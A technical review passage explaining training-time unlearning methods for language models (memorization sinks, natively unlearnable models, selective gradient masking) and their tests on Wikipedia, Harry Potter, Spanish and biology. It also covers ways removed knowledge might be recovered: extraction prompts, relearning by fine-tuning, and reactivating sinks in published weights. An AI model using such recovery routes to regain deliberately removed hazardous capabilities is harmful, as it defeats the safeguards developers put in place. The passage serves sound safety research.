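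It also leaves out absorption, which probably helps. When the story appears again in training, its sink neurons still predict much of it, so the shared neurons have little left to learn.

Two measurements support the account. The researchers first tracked the loss on a single story that appeared every 40 steps during training. Late in training, the loss still swung widely as the ordinary model learned and forgot the story, while in the model with sinks it swung less and stayed lower. In the main small experiment, they also tracked the loss on repeated stories with the sinks removed. It fell at first and then began to rise again late in training, apparently because the shared units had memorized some of the stories early on and later lost part of that memory.

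### How much memorization the sinks removed

On the children's stories, the model with its sinks deleted predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Strict separation had failed to do this. The ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. Deleting the sinks raised the loss on those stories to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so a good part of the memory was still in the shared units.

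The larger runs used models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a general collection of web text and books, and a small part was 5,000 repeated children's stories. The aim was to improve at children's stories in general, which repetition helps with, without memorizing these 5,000. An ordinary model's loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed over 50% of that gap. Validation loss matched that of ordinary training with repetition, and was equal to or lower than that of a model that saw each story only once.

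Closing half of the gap leaves a lot of memorization. If the loss were 1.5 on a new story and almost 0 on a memorized one, the halfway point would be 0.75. The model's typical probability for the right next token would be 47%, compared with 22% on a new story and nearly 100% on a fully memorized one. Such a model could no longer recite the story reliably but would still clearly favor its wording. The removal was more pronounced in a run that repeated the stories 20 times. Both models trained on only one to three tokens per parameter, which is very little, so the runs are weak evidence about models trained for much longer.

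The researchers varied the settings on the small dataset:

- **Share of sinks switched on.** The method worked across a range of values, and 30% was best. At 70% it broke down, as the forgetting argument predicts, because each sink then learns from most of the other texts as well.
- **Errors in the identifiers.** The researchers gave a repeated story a wrong identifier at some of its appearances. The method tolerated errors in up to 10% of appearances. At 50% it no longer isolated the memorized text well, since half the readings went through some other set of sinks.
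- **Model size.** Sinks isolated the repeated stories in models of every size tested, but smaller models paid for it with a larger rise in validation loss.

The 10% figure describes a different kind of error from the missing labels in the tree experiment. A story given the wrong identifier at one reading still has its own sinks in place for the other readings, but a classifier that misses a virology paper usually misses every copy of it.

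Ghosal and colleagues say on their project page that they mainly tested deleting all the sinks together, and they leave the removal of one chosen text to later work. Their paper also does not settle whether an attacker could still extract the memorized text with carefully built prompts. A second paper examined both questions a year later.

### Six million articles as separate sources

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) builds on memorization sinks and calls its models NULLs. The sinks are now part of the working model. Each source (a document or group of documents) has its own set of sinks, which stay on when the model answers questions about that source. To remove a source, the developer stops using its sinks and leaves the others available.

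The main experiment trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. The model had 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which 100 were active for each article. As before, the source determines which sinks are active. Two articles share only one or two sinks on average, but each sink serves about 75,000 articles, so only the combination of sinks is unique to an article.

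When someone enters a prompt, the model computes an average vector for it, compares this with a stored vector for each source, and activates the sinks of the closest source. After an article is removed, a question about it activates the next-closest article's sinks, and the paper tests removal by running the model with those sinks. A prompt that concerns several sources still activates the sinks of only one, a limitation that the paper leaves to future work.

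For comparison, the researchers trained a model from scratch without the target articles. They then tested three kinds of facts from those articles: unique facts, which a model doesn't learn without the article; facts that also appear in other articles; and facts that the model can infer from the rest of the training data. In an article on a small town, the year its bridge opened might be unique, the name of its river would also appear in the article on the river, and the language its people speak would follow from the country. The researchers measured a truth ratio, which is higher when the model recalls more of the facts. With the article's sinks off, the model lost the unique facts and kept the other two kinds, closely matching the model trained without the articles.

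This result is stronger than the one for memorization sinks, where deletion closed only part of the gap. The test also comes closer to measuring knowledge, since a model that can't recite an article about a bridge may still know what year the bridge opened.

The researchers tested different pool sizes on a quarter of Wikipedia. A smaller pool makes articles overlap more, and the model then recalled fewer article-specific facts even with the right sinks on, because other articles disturbed those sinks more often. The gap between the model with the sinks off and the retrained model also widened slightly, which indicates some leakage into the shared units. In a second test, the researchers raised the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 and kept the overlap constant. The truth ratio rose from about 1 to about 5.8 with the sinks on and showed no consistent change with them off, so more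 sinks let the model learn more about an article without making it harder to remove.

General ability seems intact, though the test is weak. Across four standard multiple-choice benchmarks, the model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. On Winogrande, where each question has two possible answers, the scores were 53% and 51%, so both models were close to guessing. The two models also had similar truth ratios on facts from Wikipedia, which is a more informative comparison.

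Removing an article leaves the weights of its 100 sinks in place, because thousands of other articles use them. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the model picks sinks could switch the old combination on again. A company can prevent this by running the model only on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights. It could instead delete the 100 sinks outright before publishing, but that would remove 1.25% of the pool for each article. Doing this for 55 randomly chosen articles would remove about half the pool.

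### Removing the Harry Potter books

In the second case study, the researchers removed a larger and more coherent body of text. They trained another 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens from C4 (a large collection of web pages) and the seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the books as one more cluster. They trained the comparison model on C4 alone.

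With the books' sinks on, the model predicted the text of the books and answered 200 fill-in questions about them better than the comparison model did. With the sinks off, it matched the comparison model on both. Given the opening sentence of the first book, the model with the sinks on wrote garbled prose about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, neither of which the prompt mentions. With the sinks off, it continued with a city council vote in Massachusetts.

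*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* also reports two attacks on the model with the sinks off. In the first, an algorithm searched for the shortest prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books. The researchers divided the length of each passage by the length of its shortest prompt, so a high ratio means that the model supplied much of the text from memory. The ratios were comparable to those of the model trained without the books. In the second, a relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on other parts. The loss fell at about the same rate as in the comparison model. When they instead used NPO (negative preference optimization), a post-hoc method, to remove the books from an ordinary model, fine-tuning reversed the removal within 10 steps.

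These results suggest that the shared units hold little of the books' text. However, neither attack involves switching the books' own sinks back on, which would be the easiest attack on published weights.

### A source compared with a capability

The comparison model in the Harry Potter study was still trained on everything about Harry Potter in C4, a large web crawl that likely includes reviews and fan pages. Matching that model means removing what the seven books contributed and keeping what the rest of the web says about them. This is the right result for a copyright claim, because the rights holder can object to the use of the books but not to the model learning from a newspaper that Harry Potter is a wizard.

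Keeping facts that several sources share is a failure when the goal is to remove a hazardous capability. Suppose that 40 papers describe a method for making a virus more infectious. If one paper is removed as a source, the other 39 still describe the method, so the model should keep it by the standard of the Wikipedia experiment. The argument from forgetting also implies that the method would remain. If each paper has its own sinks, training on the other 39 reinforces the method in the shared units, just as it reinforces grammar. Only the details peculiar to each paper would collect in its sinks.

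A developer could instead give all virology texts one identifier, so that they form a single large source. Ghosal and colleagues suggest topic labels as a future extension, and the clusters in the Harry Potter study are a step in that direction. But someone would then have to decide which texts are about virology, a problem that sinks had avoided. A virology text filed under another topic would train the shared units and the wrong sinks. The virology sinks probably wouldn't absorb any of it, because they are off for that text, as the forget expert in DEMix was for unlabeled stories.

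The developer must also choose the sources before training. If each publisher is treated as a source, the developer can remove a publisher but has no ready way to remove one author published by several of them. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* lists removal requests that cut across the predefined sources as an open problem. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

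## Selective gradient masking tested on removing Spanish

A developer who wants to remove a whole subject rather than a single source has to label texts by topic and will miss some. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published selective gradient masking (SGTM), a version of gradient routing aimed at this problem. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler, the first two names on the 2024 paper, also worked on it.

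The researchers first tested SGTM by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its knowledge of Spanish. Spanish is harmless, but the language of every story is known for certain, so the researchers could hide an exact share of the labels and measure how much Spanish the shared weights learned.

### How SGTM divides the weights

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, W1, turns a token's vector into the activations of the hidden units, and each unit has its own column of W1. The second, W2, turns the activations back into a vector, and each unit has its own row of W2. Researchers call W2 the down-projection because its output is shorter than its input (512 numbers compared with 2,048 in this model). Reserving a hidden unit means reserving its column of W1, its row of W2, and its bias, which is a number the unit adds to its sum whatever the input.

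Attention heads divide in much the same way. Each head has query and key matrices, which determine how much it takes from each earlier token, and a value matrix, which determines what it takes. An output matrix, W_O, combines the results of all heads and has separate rows for each head.

In the Spanish experiment, the researchers reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each of the model's 12 blocks:

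| Part of a block | Size | In the removable region |
|---|---|---|
| W1, incoming weights of the MLP | 512 × 2,048 | 64 columns |
| Biases of the hidden units | 2,048 | 64 |
| W2, outgoing weights of the MLP | 2,048 × 512 | 64 rows |
| Bias on the MLP's output | 512 | None |
| Query, key and value matrices | 3 × 512 × 16 for each head | Those of one head |
| W_O, output matrix of attention | 512 × 512 | 16 rows |
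| Bias on attention's output | 512 | None |

The two output biases stay with the shared weights because they do not belong to any one unit or head. The removable region has about 1.2 million weights, just under 2% of the model.

By default, forget text cannot change the embeddings either. The researchers made an exception here, because Spanish text contains many tokens that do not occur in the English stories. The exception covers a lot of weights. The embedding table has 50,257 rows of 512 numbers, about 40% of the whole model, and the model uses the same table at the output to score each possible next token. All of the Spanish text trained this table, and ablation leaves it in place. (The normalization layers, which rescale vectors inside the blocks and have very few weights, also learn from all text.)

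### What each kind of text may change

SGTM follows the three rules from the example with four hidden units: labeled forget text changes only the removable region, the model processes labeled retain text with that region set to zero, and it trains on unlabeled text as usual. To enforce the first rule, the program calculates all the gradients, then sets those of the shared weights to zero before updating the model.

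An optimizer is the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The common optimizer AdamW sizes its steps using running averages of past gradients. A weight can therefore still move when its gradient is zero, and a run of zeros distorts its averages. Roland and colleagues, following Shilov and colleagues, give each set of weights its own AdamW optimizer, which keeps the two sets' averages separate.

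The rule for retain text counters co-adaptation. In the earlier two-unit example, the reserved unit always supplied 1 toward a right answer of 3, so the general unit learned to supply only 2. Suppose the reserved unit is now off for a quarter of the ordinary texts, and the other three quarters are unlabeled and can train both units. The general unit must reach 3 by itself on the first group, so the reserved unit must add 0 on the second. Training on both groups therefore favors a network that does not need the reserved unit for ordinary text. In an example this small, the reserved unit would also lose what it had learned from the repeated story, because it is equally active on every text. A real unit can keep its outgoing weights and learn incoming weights that leave it inactive on ordinary text.

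SGTM has no repair step after ablation like the one in Expand, Route, Ablate.

### Masking the gradients of weights or of activations

The 2024 method also tried to keep forget text from training the original units, but it masked the gradients of their activations. A single MLP with an input of 1, one shared hidden unit and one reserved unit shows the difference. The shared unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and the reserved unit has weights of 1 and 0.3. Each unit passes positive values on unchanged, so the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 1.3.

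Suppose the text belongs to the forget set and the gradient at the MLP's output is −0.4, so a higher output would lower the loss. The gradient for an outgoing weight is the unit's activation times −0.4. The gradient for an incoming weight is the input times the unit's outgoing weight times −0.4. Each unit also passes a gradient back to earlier layers, equal to its incoming weight times its outgoing weight times −0.4.

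| Gradient | Ordinary training | Mask on the shared activation | Mask on the shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared unit, incoming weight | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared unit, outgoing weight | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Reserved unit, incoming weight | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Reserved unit, outgoing weight | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Signal to earlier layers | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.52 |

A mask on the activation protects the shared unit's incoming weight but not its outgoing weight, because the gradient reaches the outgoing weight before the mask. The outgoing weight therefore receives the full update of −0.80, the largest in the table. In a real model, forget text would train the shared rows of the down-projection the same way in every masked layer.

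The last row shows why the same mask disturbs training. Earlier layers receive −0.12 instead of the correct signal of −0.52, as if the shared unit had no part in the prediction. The masked signal can even have the wrong sign. If the reserved unit's outgoing weight were −0.3, with the same gradient at the output, the correct signal would be −0.28 and the masked one +0.12. Earlier layers still get some correct information, because a block adds the MLP's result to the vector it received, so part of the gradient bypasses the MLP. But the total is still wrong, even for the reserved units in those layers, which are supposed to learn from the text.

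SGTM computes the correct gradients for the whole network, then discards those for the shared weights. The reserved units in every layer therefore learn from accurate gradients, and the shared weights in the blocks learn nothing from the labeled forget text.

### The same stories in two languages

Shilov and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Haiku translate the entire TinyStories collection from English into Spanish. The English text has 466 million tokens and the Spanish has 718 million, because the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) was built mainly for English and splits Spanish into more fragments. They trained a model with 64 million parameters for one pass over the combined 1.2 billion tokens. This is close to the 20 tokens per parameter that a common rule of thumb recommends, and far more than the one to three in the larger memorization-sink runs.

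English was the retain set and Spanish was the forget set. With perfect labels, all the Spanish stories were labeled "forget", a quarter of the English stories were labeled "retain", and the rest of the English stories were unlabeled. To imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish, the researchers moved a share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled group. When they moved 20%, the model trained on about 144 million Spanish tokens without masking.

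They compared SGTM with data filtering and with the 2024 method. They trained the filtered model once on everything except the labeled Spanish, so its data still included the Spanish that the labels had missed. For the 2024 method, the researchers describe masks that set the activation gradients of the shared units to zero. Cloud and colleagues had used reversed and word-dependent factors to remove stories about trees, and had repaired the model afterward, so the comparison is probably with a simpler version than theirs.

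Spanish is an easy target in some respects. Much of its vocabulary is absent from the English stories, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with harmless biology. The hidden stories also resemble the labeled ones, as they did in the tree experiment. The method must work on Spanish if it is to work on subjects like hazardous biology, but good results on Spanish are only weak evidence that it will.

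### Calibrated loss

Ablation can raise the loss on Spanish without removing all of the model's knowledge of Spanish. Spanish tokens almost never come next in English text, so training on English lowers their probability. The removable region can raise that probability again when the text is in Spanish. Without the region, the model may give Spanish tokens almost no probability, even in Spanish text. Its loss on some tokens could then exceed 10.8, the loss from giving all 50,257 tokens equal probability, while it still has useful information about which Spanish word comes next.

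The researchers therefore calibrated each model before measuring its loss. A language model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Calibration adds one trained number to each token's score, the same number in every context:

probability of token i = exp(score of i + bias of i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score of j + bias of j)

They trained these 50,257 biases after the rest of the training, with the other weights fixed, to minimize

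forget loss + 100 × retain loss.

The factor of 100 means that lowering the Spanish loss by 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the English loss by less than 0.01. Calibration therefore recovers Spanish performance where doing so barely raises the English loss.

Suppose an ablated model gives a Spanish token a probability of one in ten million wherever it should appear, for a loss of 16.1. Adding a bias of 5 to the token's logit multiplies its probability by nearly 150 and lowers the loss to about 11.1. On English text, the token's probability remains too small to noticeably affect the loss. But a bias can't make the model learn that "niña" is more likely after "una" than after "un", because it raises the token's logit equally in both places. The loss that remains after calibration therefore reflects a failure to predict Spanish in context, not just a low overall probability for Spanish tokens.

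The researchers calibrated every model this way, including filtered models that had never seen Spanish. The calibration removes only the simplest kind of suppression. If shared weights made the correct tokens less likely only after a Spanish opening, a constant bias could not offset the effect.

### Results as labels go missing

The filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories escaped the filter. A few percent of 718 million tokens is a lot of text for learning a language at the level of a children's story. Spanish loss declined more slowly for SGTM and the 2024 method. SGTM had the highest Spanish loss of the three methods at every nonzero share of missing labels that Shilov and colleagues tested. It also had a lower English loss than the 2024 method throughout, so it improved on that method in both respects.

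However, SGTM's English loss was also higher than the filtered model's. As in the tree experiment, the model might be worse at Spanish only because it is worse at everything. The researchers checked this at 1% missing labels, which leaves about 7 million Spanish tokens in the unlabeled group. They saved each model at regular intervals and compared versions with the same English loss. SGTM's Spanish loss was higher than the filtered model's at every level of English loss, so general weakness alone does not explain the result. At the end of training, SGTM's Spanish loss almost equaled that of a model trained with a perfect filter.

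This is better evidence than the tree experiment, where general damage could explain most of the margin. But it comes from one small model on one artificial task. The comparison also matches the models only on average English loss, and ablation might harm Spanish more than English for reasons unrelated to where the knowledge is stored.

### What the removal cost in English

With 1% of the labels missing, SGTM finished training at roughly the English loss that the filtered model had reached after 80% of its run. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because the learning rate falls toward the end of a run, which usually lowers the loss further. A shorter filtered run that included this drop would probably have reached the same loss with less than 80% of the training.

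The filtered run was also much shorter, covering about 473 million tokens, while SGTM trained on all 1.18 billion. Both models saw the same English text, but SGTM ended up slightly worse at English after two and a half times as much training. The difference in training length is mostly due to Spanish making up 61% of the data. For a subject that makes up 1% of a corpus, training on the forget set would lengthen the run very little.

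The rules suggest two possible reasons for the weaker English. The removable region was switched on during training on three quarters of the English text, so the model could have stored some of its English there and lost it when the region was removed. The shared weights may also still have depended partly on the region, even though a quarter of the English text trained them without it. The English loss alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

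With perfect labels, SGTM removes Spanish no better than data filtering does. A perfect filter keeps every Spanish story out of the training data, and SGTM can at best match that result. Shilov and colleagues say they neither expected nor aimed to beat perfect filtering.

### Classifiers that make both kinds of error

A real classifier also marks harmless text for removal, so the researchers varied both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. The true positive rate (recall) is the share of Spanish it marks as forget data, and the false positive rate is the share of English it marks by mistake. For each pair of rates, the marked text became the labeled forget set and the unmarked text became the unlabeled set. A fixed 10% of the English served as labeled retain text. The researchers then trained one model with SGTM and one with filtering, and subtracted the filtered model's losses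 from the SGTM model's.

For example, at a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, the filter discards about 646 million Spanish tokens and 47 million English ones. The filtered model trains without restriction on the 72 million Spanish tokens that remain. SGTM keeps the text that the filter discards, but uses it to update only the removable region and the embeddings.

SGTM had a higher English loss than filtering over most of the grid. The gap was widest when the classifier had a high true positive rate and few false positives, and it shrank as the classifier got worse. SGTM removed clearly more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering at most points where the classifier missed any Spanish. Its advantage was especially large when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Filtering could match SGTM only with a true positive rate of 100%.

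Developers can locate their own classifier on this grid. A classifier usually gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a text counts as forget data. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the grid, so varying the threshold traces a curve, along which the benefits and drawbacks of SGTM change. A threshold low enough to catch all forget data would remove the need for SGTM, but with a weak classifier it would also discard much of the useful data.

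The grid does not transfer directly to a rare subject, because most of this corpus is Spanish. With the rates in the example above, 93% of the text labeled as forget data is Spanish. If Spanish made up only 1% of the corpus, the same rates would produce a labeled forget set that was about 8% Spanish and 92% English. The removable region would then train mostly on English and might no longer specialize in Spanish enough to absorb the stories that the classifier missed. A developer with a rare forget set would need a far lower false positive rate to reproduce the conditions of this experiment.

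### Measuring leakage

A higher loss shows that SGTM kept some Spanish out of the shared weights, but it does not show how much got in. Shilov and colleagues therefore express the Spanish that remains after ablation as an amount of text. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English data plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. Given the loss of an ablated SGTM model, they find the two ordinary models with the nearest losses and interpolate between them. The result is the number of Spanish tokens that an ordinary model would have needed to be equally good at Spanish. Leakage is that number as a share of the unlabeled Spanish:

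leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabeled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

With 20% of the labels missing, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed.

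In the model with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the labels were missing. At 40%, the unlabeled Spanish is about 287 million tokens, so 2% leakage would be equivalent to nearly 6 million tokens. That is a small share of the text, but it could still be a fair amount of material for a dangerous subject that can be learned from few examples.

Several things can bias the leakage figure. The researchers measured leakage without calibrating the losses, to keep the comparison across model sizes simple. Without calibration, losses can look too high after ablation, which would make leakage look too low. The SGTM model is also weaker at English than an ordinary model, and some of that weakness probably carries over to Spanish stories, for example in keeping track of who is in the story, which would lower the figure further. The embeddings could raise it,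 because they also learned from the labeled Spanish, and the calculation counts any benefit from this as if it had come from the unlabeled stories. The 0.7% leakage is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even if the true value were ten times as high, the shared weights would have retained far less Spanish than under filtering.

### Leakage in larger models

The researchers repeated the measurement on four models of different sizes. They increased the training data roughly in proportion to the parameters and always reserved one head and 64 hidden units per block, so the removable region became a smaller part of the model as the model grew:

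| Parameters | Hidden units per block | Share of hidden units reserved | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 512 | 12.5% | 3,989 |
| 18 million | 1,024 | 6.3% | 9,204 |
| 34 million | 1,536 | 4.2% | 17,484 |
| 64 million | 2,048 | 3.1% | 33,120 |

Leakage was lower in the larger models at every share of missing labels. The reserved share of the network fell to a quarter of what it had been, so a larger reserved share cannot explain the improvement. The experiment increased model size and training length together, so the improvement might come from the greater size itself or from the longer training, which gives the reserved region more labeled Spanish to specialize on.

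Shilov and colleagues contrast this trend with work on data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful examples in the training data. In that work, a nearly constant number of examples was enough to influence models of different sizes. A filter would then have to become more accurate as models and their data grow, because a fixed error rate lets through more text from a larger dataset. SGTM might compensate for the growth in data by leaking a smaller share.

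But leakage is a ratio, and the number of leaked examples may matter more for safety. The largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, with the same batch size, so at an equal share of missing labels it trained on about eight times as much unlabeled Spanish. The equivalent amount of leaked text would therefore rise unless leakage fell to an eighth or less. The models are also small and differ in size by only a factor of eight, so their trend is weak evidence about leakage in larger models, such as those of up to 5 billion parameters that Roland and colleagues later trained with a related method.

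### Where the gradients go

Low leakage is consistent with absorption, the tendency of a model to learn unlabeled forget data in the removable region. To test this more directly, the researchers took a model trained with perfect labels and gave it unseen English and Spanish stories. They treated every story as unlabeled, applying no masks and keeping the removable region on, and calculated which weights an ordinary training step would change.

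For each story, they computed the norm of the gradient, which is the length of the vector formed by all the individual gradients. The removable region is much smaller than the rest of the model, so they divided this norm by the norm of the weights. The resulting relative gradient norm indicates how strongly a story would change a set of weights relative to their size.

The relative gradient norm was higher in the removable region than in the shared weights on Spanish stories, and lower on English stories. The removable region also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. So once labeled Spanish has specialized the region, unlabeled Spanish trains it strongly without any mask. Shilov and colleagues think this confirms the absorption that Cloud and colleagues had proposed.

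The shared weights fit this account less well. Spanish stories updated them almost as strongly as English stories did, but should have barely changed them if absorption simply kept the shared weights from learning Spanish. Yet the measured leakage is around 1%, and the loss on Spanish changes little with up to 20% of the labels missing.

The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. After a hundred steps of equal length, a weight vector is a hundred step-lengths from its starting point if the steps all go in the same direction, but only about ten if their directions are unrelated. Spanish stories might therefore change the shared weights without adding much knowledge of Spanish, or the English stories in between might undo the changes. Measuring the norms is not enough to distinguish these cases from real learning. Shilov and colleagues leave the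 geometry of the updates to future work.

The leakage figure could also be low even if traces of Spanish remained in the shared weights. Unlabeled Spanish trains these weights while the removable region is on, so they could learn Spanish in a form that works only together with the region and becomes useless after ablation. A relearning test could help distinguish the explanations, since a model with such traces should recover its Spanish faster than a filtered one, but the researchers ran this test only on their later biology model. The test of gradient norms also used a finished model trained with perfect labels, so it does not show how the updates were distributed early in training, before the region had specialized, or in a model that had trained on hidden Spanish throughout.

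## Selective gradient masking tested on removing biology

In their second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a larger model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Biology is harder to separate from other text than Spanish is from English, because it overlaps with medicine, chemistry and many other subjects. They also took the labels from an existing classifier, which made errors of its own, whereas in the first experiment they chose at random which stories to mislabel.

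### Labels for whole articles

The model had 254 million parameters in 16 blocks, and its training text contained 3.7 billion tokens. A Wikipedia classification service scores articles on 64 topics, such as "Biology", "Films" and "Military and warfare", and the researchers labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic. The forget set consisted of the articles labeled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million.

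A single label describes a whole article only crudely. An article on penicillin probably counts as medicine, even if half of it explains how the drug breaks down bacterial cell walls. Articles labeled as biology can also cover other subjects, as an article on the horse may have long passages about cavalry and racing. The researchers added no labeling errors because they expected articles with other labels to contain biology anyway. But nobody knows how much biology those articles contain, so the researchers could not calculate leakage as they had for Spanish.

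SGTM treated all the biology articles as labeled forget text. A random 10% of the other articles served as labeled retain text, and the remaining 90% were unlabeled. The removable region consisted of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block, about 1.7% of the model's weights. This time, training on biology text could not change the embeddings.

Some biology inevitably reaches the shared weights under these rules. Medical articles in the labeled 10% trained the shared weights with the removable region switched off, so the region could absorb biology only from the other 90%.

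The researchers compared SGTM with two kinds of data filtering. The weak filter removed only the articles labeled as biology. The strict filter also removed three neighboring categories that probably contain a lot of biology: medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, or about 5.1 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on more of the remaining text in place of what was removed.

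The three test sets covered biology, the three neighboring categories, and general topics (culture, geography, history and society). Physics, mathematics and computing were in the training text but not in the test sets. The losses are averages over three runs, with the same calibration as in the Spanish experiment.

### What each method removed and what it cost

SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter at any given loss on general topics, so general weakness can't explain its result. Its biology loss was also higher at any given loss on the neighboring sciences.

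The compute penalties show how large the differences were at the end of training. Because the researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, training compute grows with the square of model size, and each penalty corresponds to an ordinary model of a certain size. The figures in parentheses give that size in millions of parameters, calculated from the penalties:

| Method | Biology | Neighboring sciences | General topics |
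|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, after ablation | 99% (25) | 38% (200) | 5% (248) |
| Weak filter | 95% (57) | 7% (245) | −10% (266) |
| Strict filter | 96% (51) | 67% (146) | −15% (272) |

On biology, the SGTM model was only as good as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute, while the filtered models matched one trained with 4% or 5%. The 1% figure is less certain than it looks because it falls below the range used to fit the scaling law. The smallest model in that range had 34 million parameters and took 1.8% of the full model's compute.

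SGTM did worse on biology than the strict filter, which is odd because the strictly filtered model never saw a medical article, while the SGTM model learned from all of them. One explanation is that the removable region absorbed biology from articles on every subject, including biographies and geography, which the strict filter left in. Another is that ablation made the model worse at handling biology text than if it had never learned biology. Both may be true, and the loss cannot distinguish between them, which is one reason the researchers also ran a relearning test.

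The penalties on the neighboring sciences have different causes. The weak filter removed no medicine or chemistry articles, but it did remove biology articles, which help a model predict medical ones, and the extra training on other text did not make up for the loss. The strict filter's penalty of 67% comes from removing the neighboring articles. SGTM trained on these articles but probably learned part of their content in the removable region, where ablation deleted it. That loss is intended insofar as the content was biology. Shilov and colleagues see the result as a sign that SGTM kept knowledge of medicine and chemistry that strict filtering discards, while learning less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did.

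That reading is reasonable, but 38% is still a lot to lose. A developer who wants a model that is good at medicine would get a much better one from the weak filter, though somewhat more biology knowledge would remain.

The SGTM model had a compute penalty of about 5% on general topics. The researchers use this figure in their results but give 6% in their introduction and at the end of the appendix on compute penalties. Most of the penalty could come from the 3.7% of the text that did not train the shared weights. The model may also have stored some general knowledge in the removable region and lost it in the ablation. The researchers derived the penalty from the final loss, so it measures how much less the model learned and excludes any extra time for masking. The appendix's explanation, that the penalty comes from the extra computation for masking, therefore can't be right as it stands.

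The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general topics partly because they used the freed steps to train on other text. The comparison is fair, since a developer who filters can use the saved compute for something else. But the extra text doesn't fully explain the gain. The weak filter freed only 3.7% of the steps, enough for about 4% more text on other subjects, yet the gain was 10%. The model may have used capacity that biology would otherwise have taken up. Some of the gain may also be noise, since with β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, a 10% gain corresponds to a loss only 1% lower.

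A developer who would otherwise filter should compare SGTM with filtering rather than with the ordinary model. On general topics, the SGTM model has a compute ratio of 0.95, which is about 14% lower than the weakly filtered model's ratio of 1.10 and about 17% lower than the strictly filtered model's.

### Whether filtering is enough

For this task, most developers would choose the weak filter, which filters out the labeled articles, over SGTM. The filter removed 95% of the measured biology ability, in compute terms, and improved the model on general topics. SGTM removed 99% but made the model worse at everything else.

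Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the high penalty might make filtering look practical here, but they attribute this to the limits of their experiment. Loss is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the most capable models might learn a dangerous capability from the few texts a filter misses.

The answer is plausible, but it depends on SGTM continuing to catch mislabeled text as models grow. The biology experiment does not test this, and the falling leakage in the Spanish experiment is only weak evidence for it. The point about loss also applies to both methods, because if a 95% penalty might hide a useful capability, so might a 99% one.

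*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) had used absorption to argue for routing over filtering a few months earlier, and a commenter called absorption the crux of the argument. The Wikipedia result is some evidence of absorption, since the SGTM model was trained on the medical articles and still ended up worse at biology than the weakly filtered model. It would be stronger evidence if damage from the ablation could be ruled out.

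Filtering has also become more precise and now takes little compute. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a pipeline that first checks documents against a list of about 6,000 terms and then applies a classifier. Filtering over 400 million documents this way added less than 1% to the compute, compared with 5% for SGTM. A finer filter may help with the precision of the labels. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, reports that filtering individual tokens gave a better tradeoff than filtering whole documents when removing medical knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering slowed learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, while performance in related fields was maintained.

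In the same terms, SGTM's 99% penalty is a slowdown by a factor of about 100, and the weak filter's 95% penalty is a slowdown by a factor of 20. The models, subjects and training texts differ too much for a direct comparison. But a token filter can remove a paragraph of biology from an article about something else, and such paragraphs are what make Wikipedia's labels noisy. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM only with filters that remove whole articles, so their results don't show whether SGTM would also have an advantage over a finer filter.

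### Which weights need protection

SGTM keeps labeled forget text from changing any shared weights. To test whether it must be this strict, the researchers trained several looser or different versions on the same task. All reserved 64 hidden units per block, and those that also reserved attention weights reserved one head.

| Version | What happens on labeled biology text | Biology removed for a given loss elsewhere |
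|---|---|---|
| SGTM | Only the removable region learns | Most |
| SGTM with joint projections | The output matrices of the MLPs and attention also learn | Less than with either filter |
| SGTM with joint attention | The output matrices and all attention weights also learn | Less than with either filter |
| Activation masking | The shared units and heads are off | About as with the weak filter |
| Gradient routing as in 2024 | A mask blocks gradients at the shared activations in some layers | About as with the weak filter |

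Joint weights are weights that all text can change and that stay in the model after ablation. The two SGTM versions with joint weights ended with lower loss on general topics and the neighboring sciences than standard SGTM, as one would expect when more of the model can learn from more of the text. But they kept so much biology that simple filtering gave a better tradeoff.

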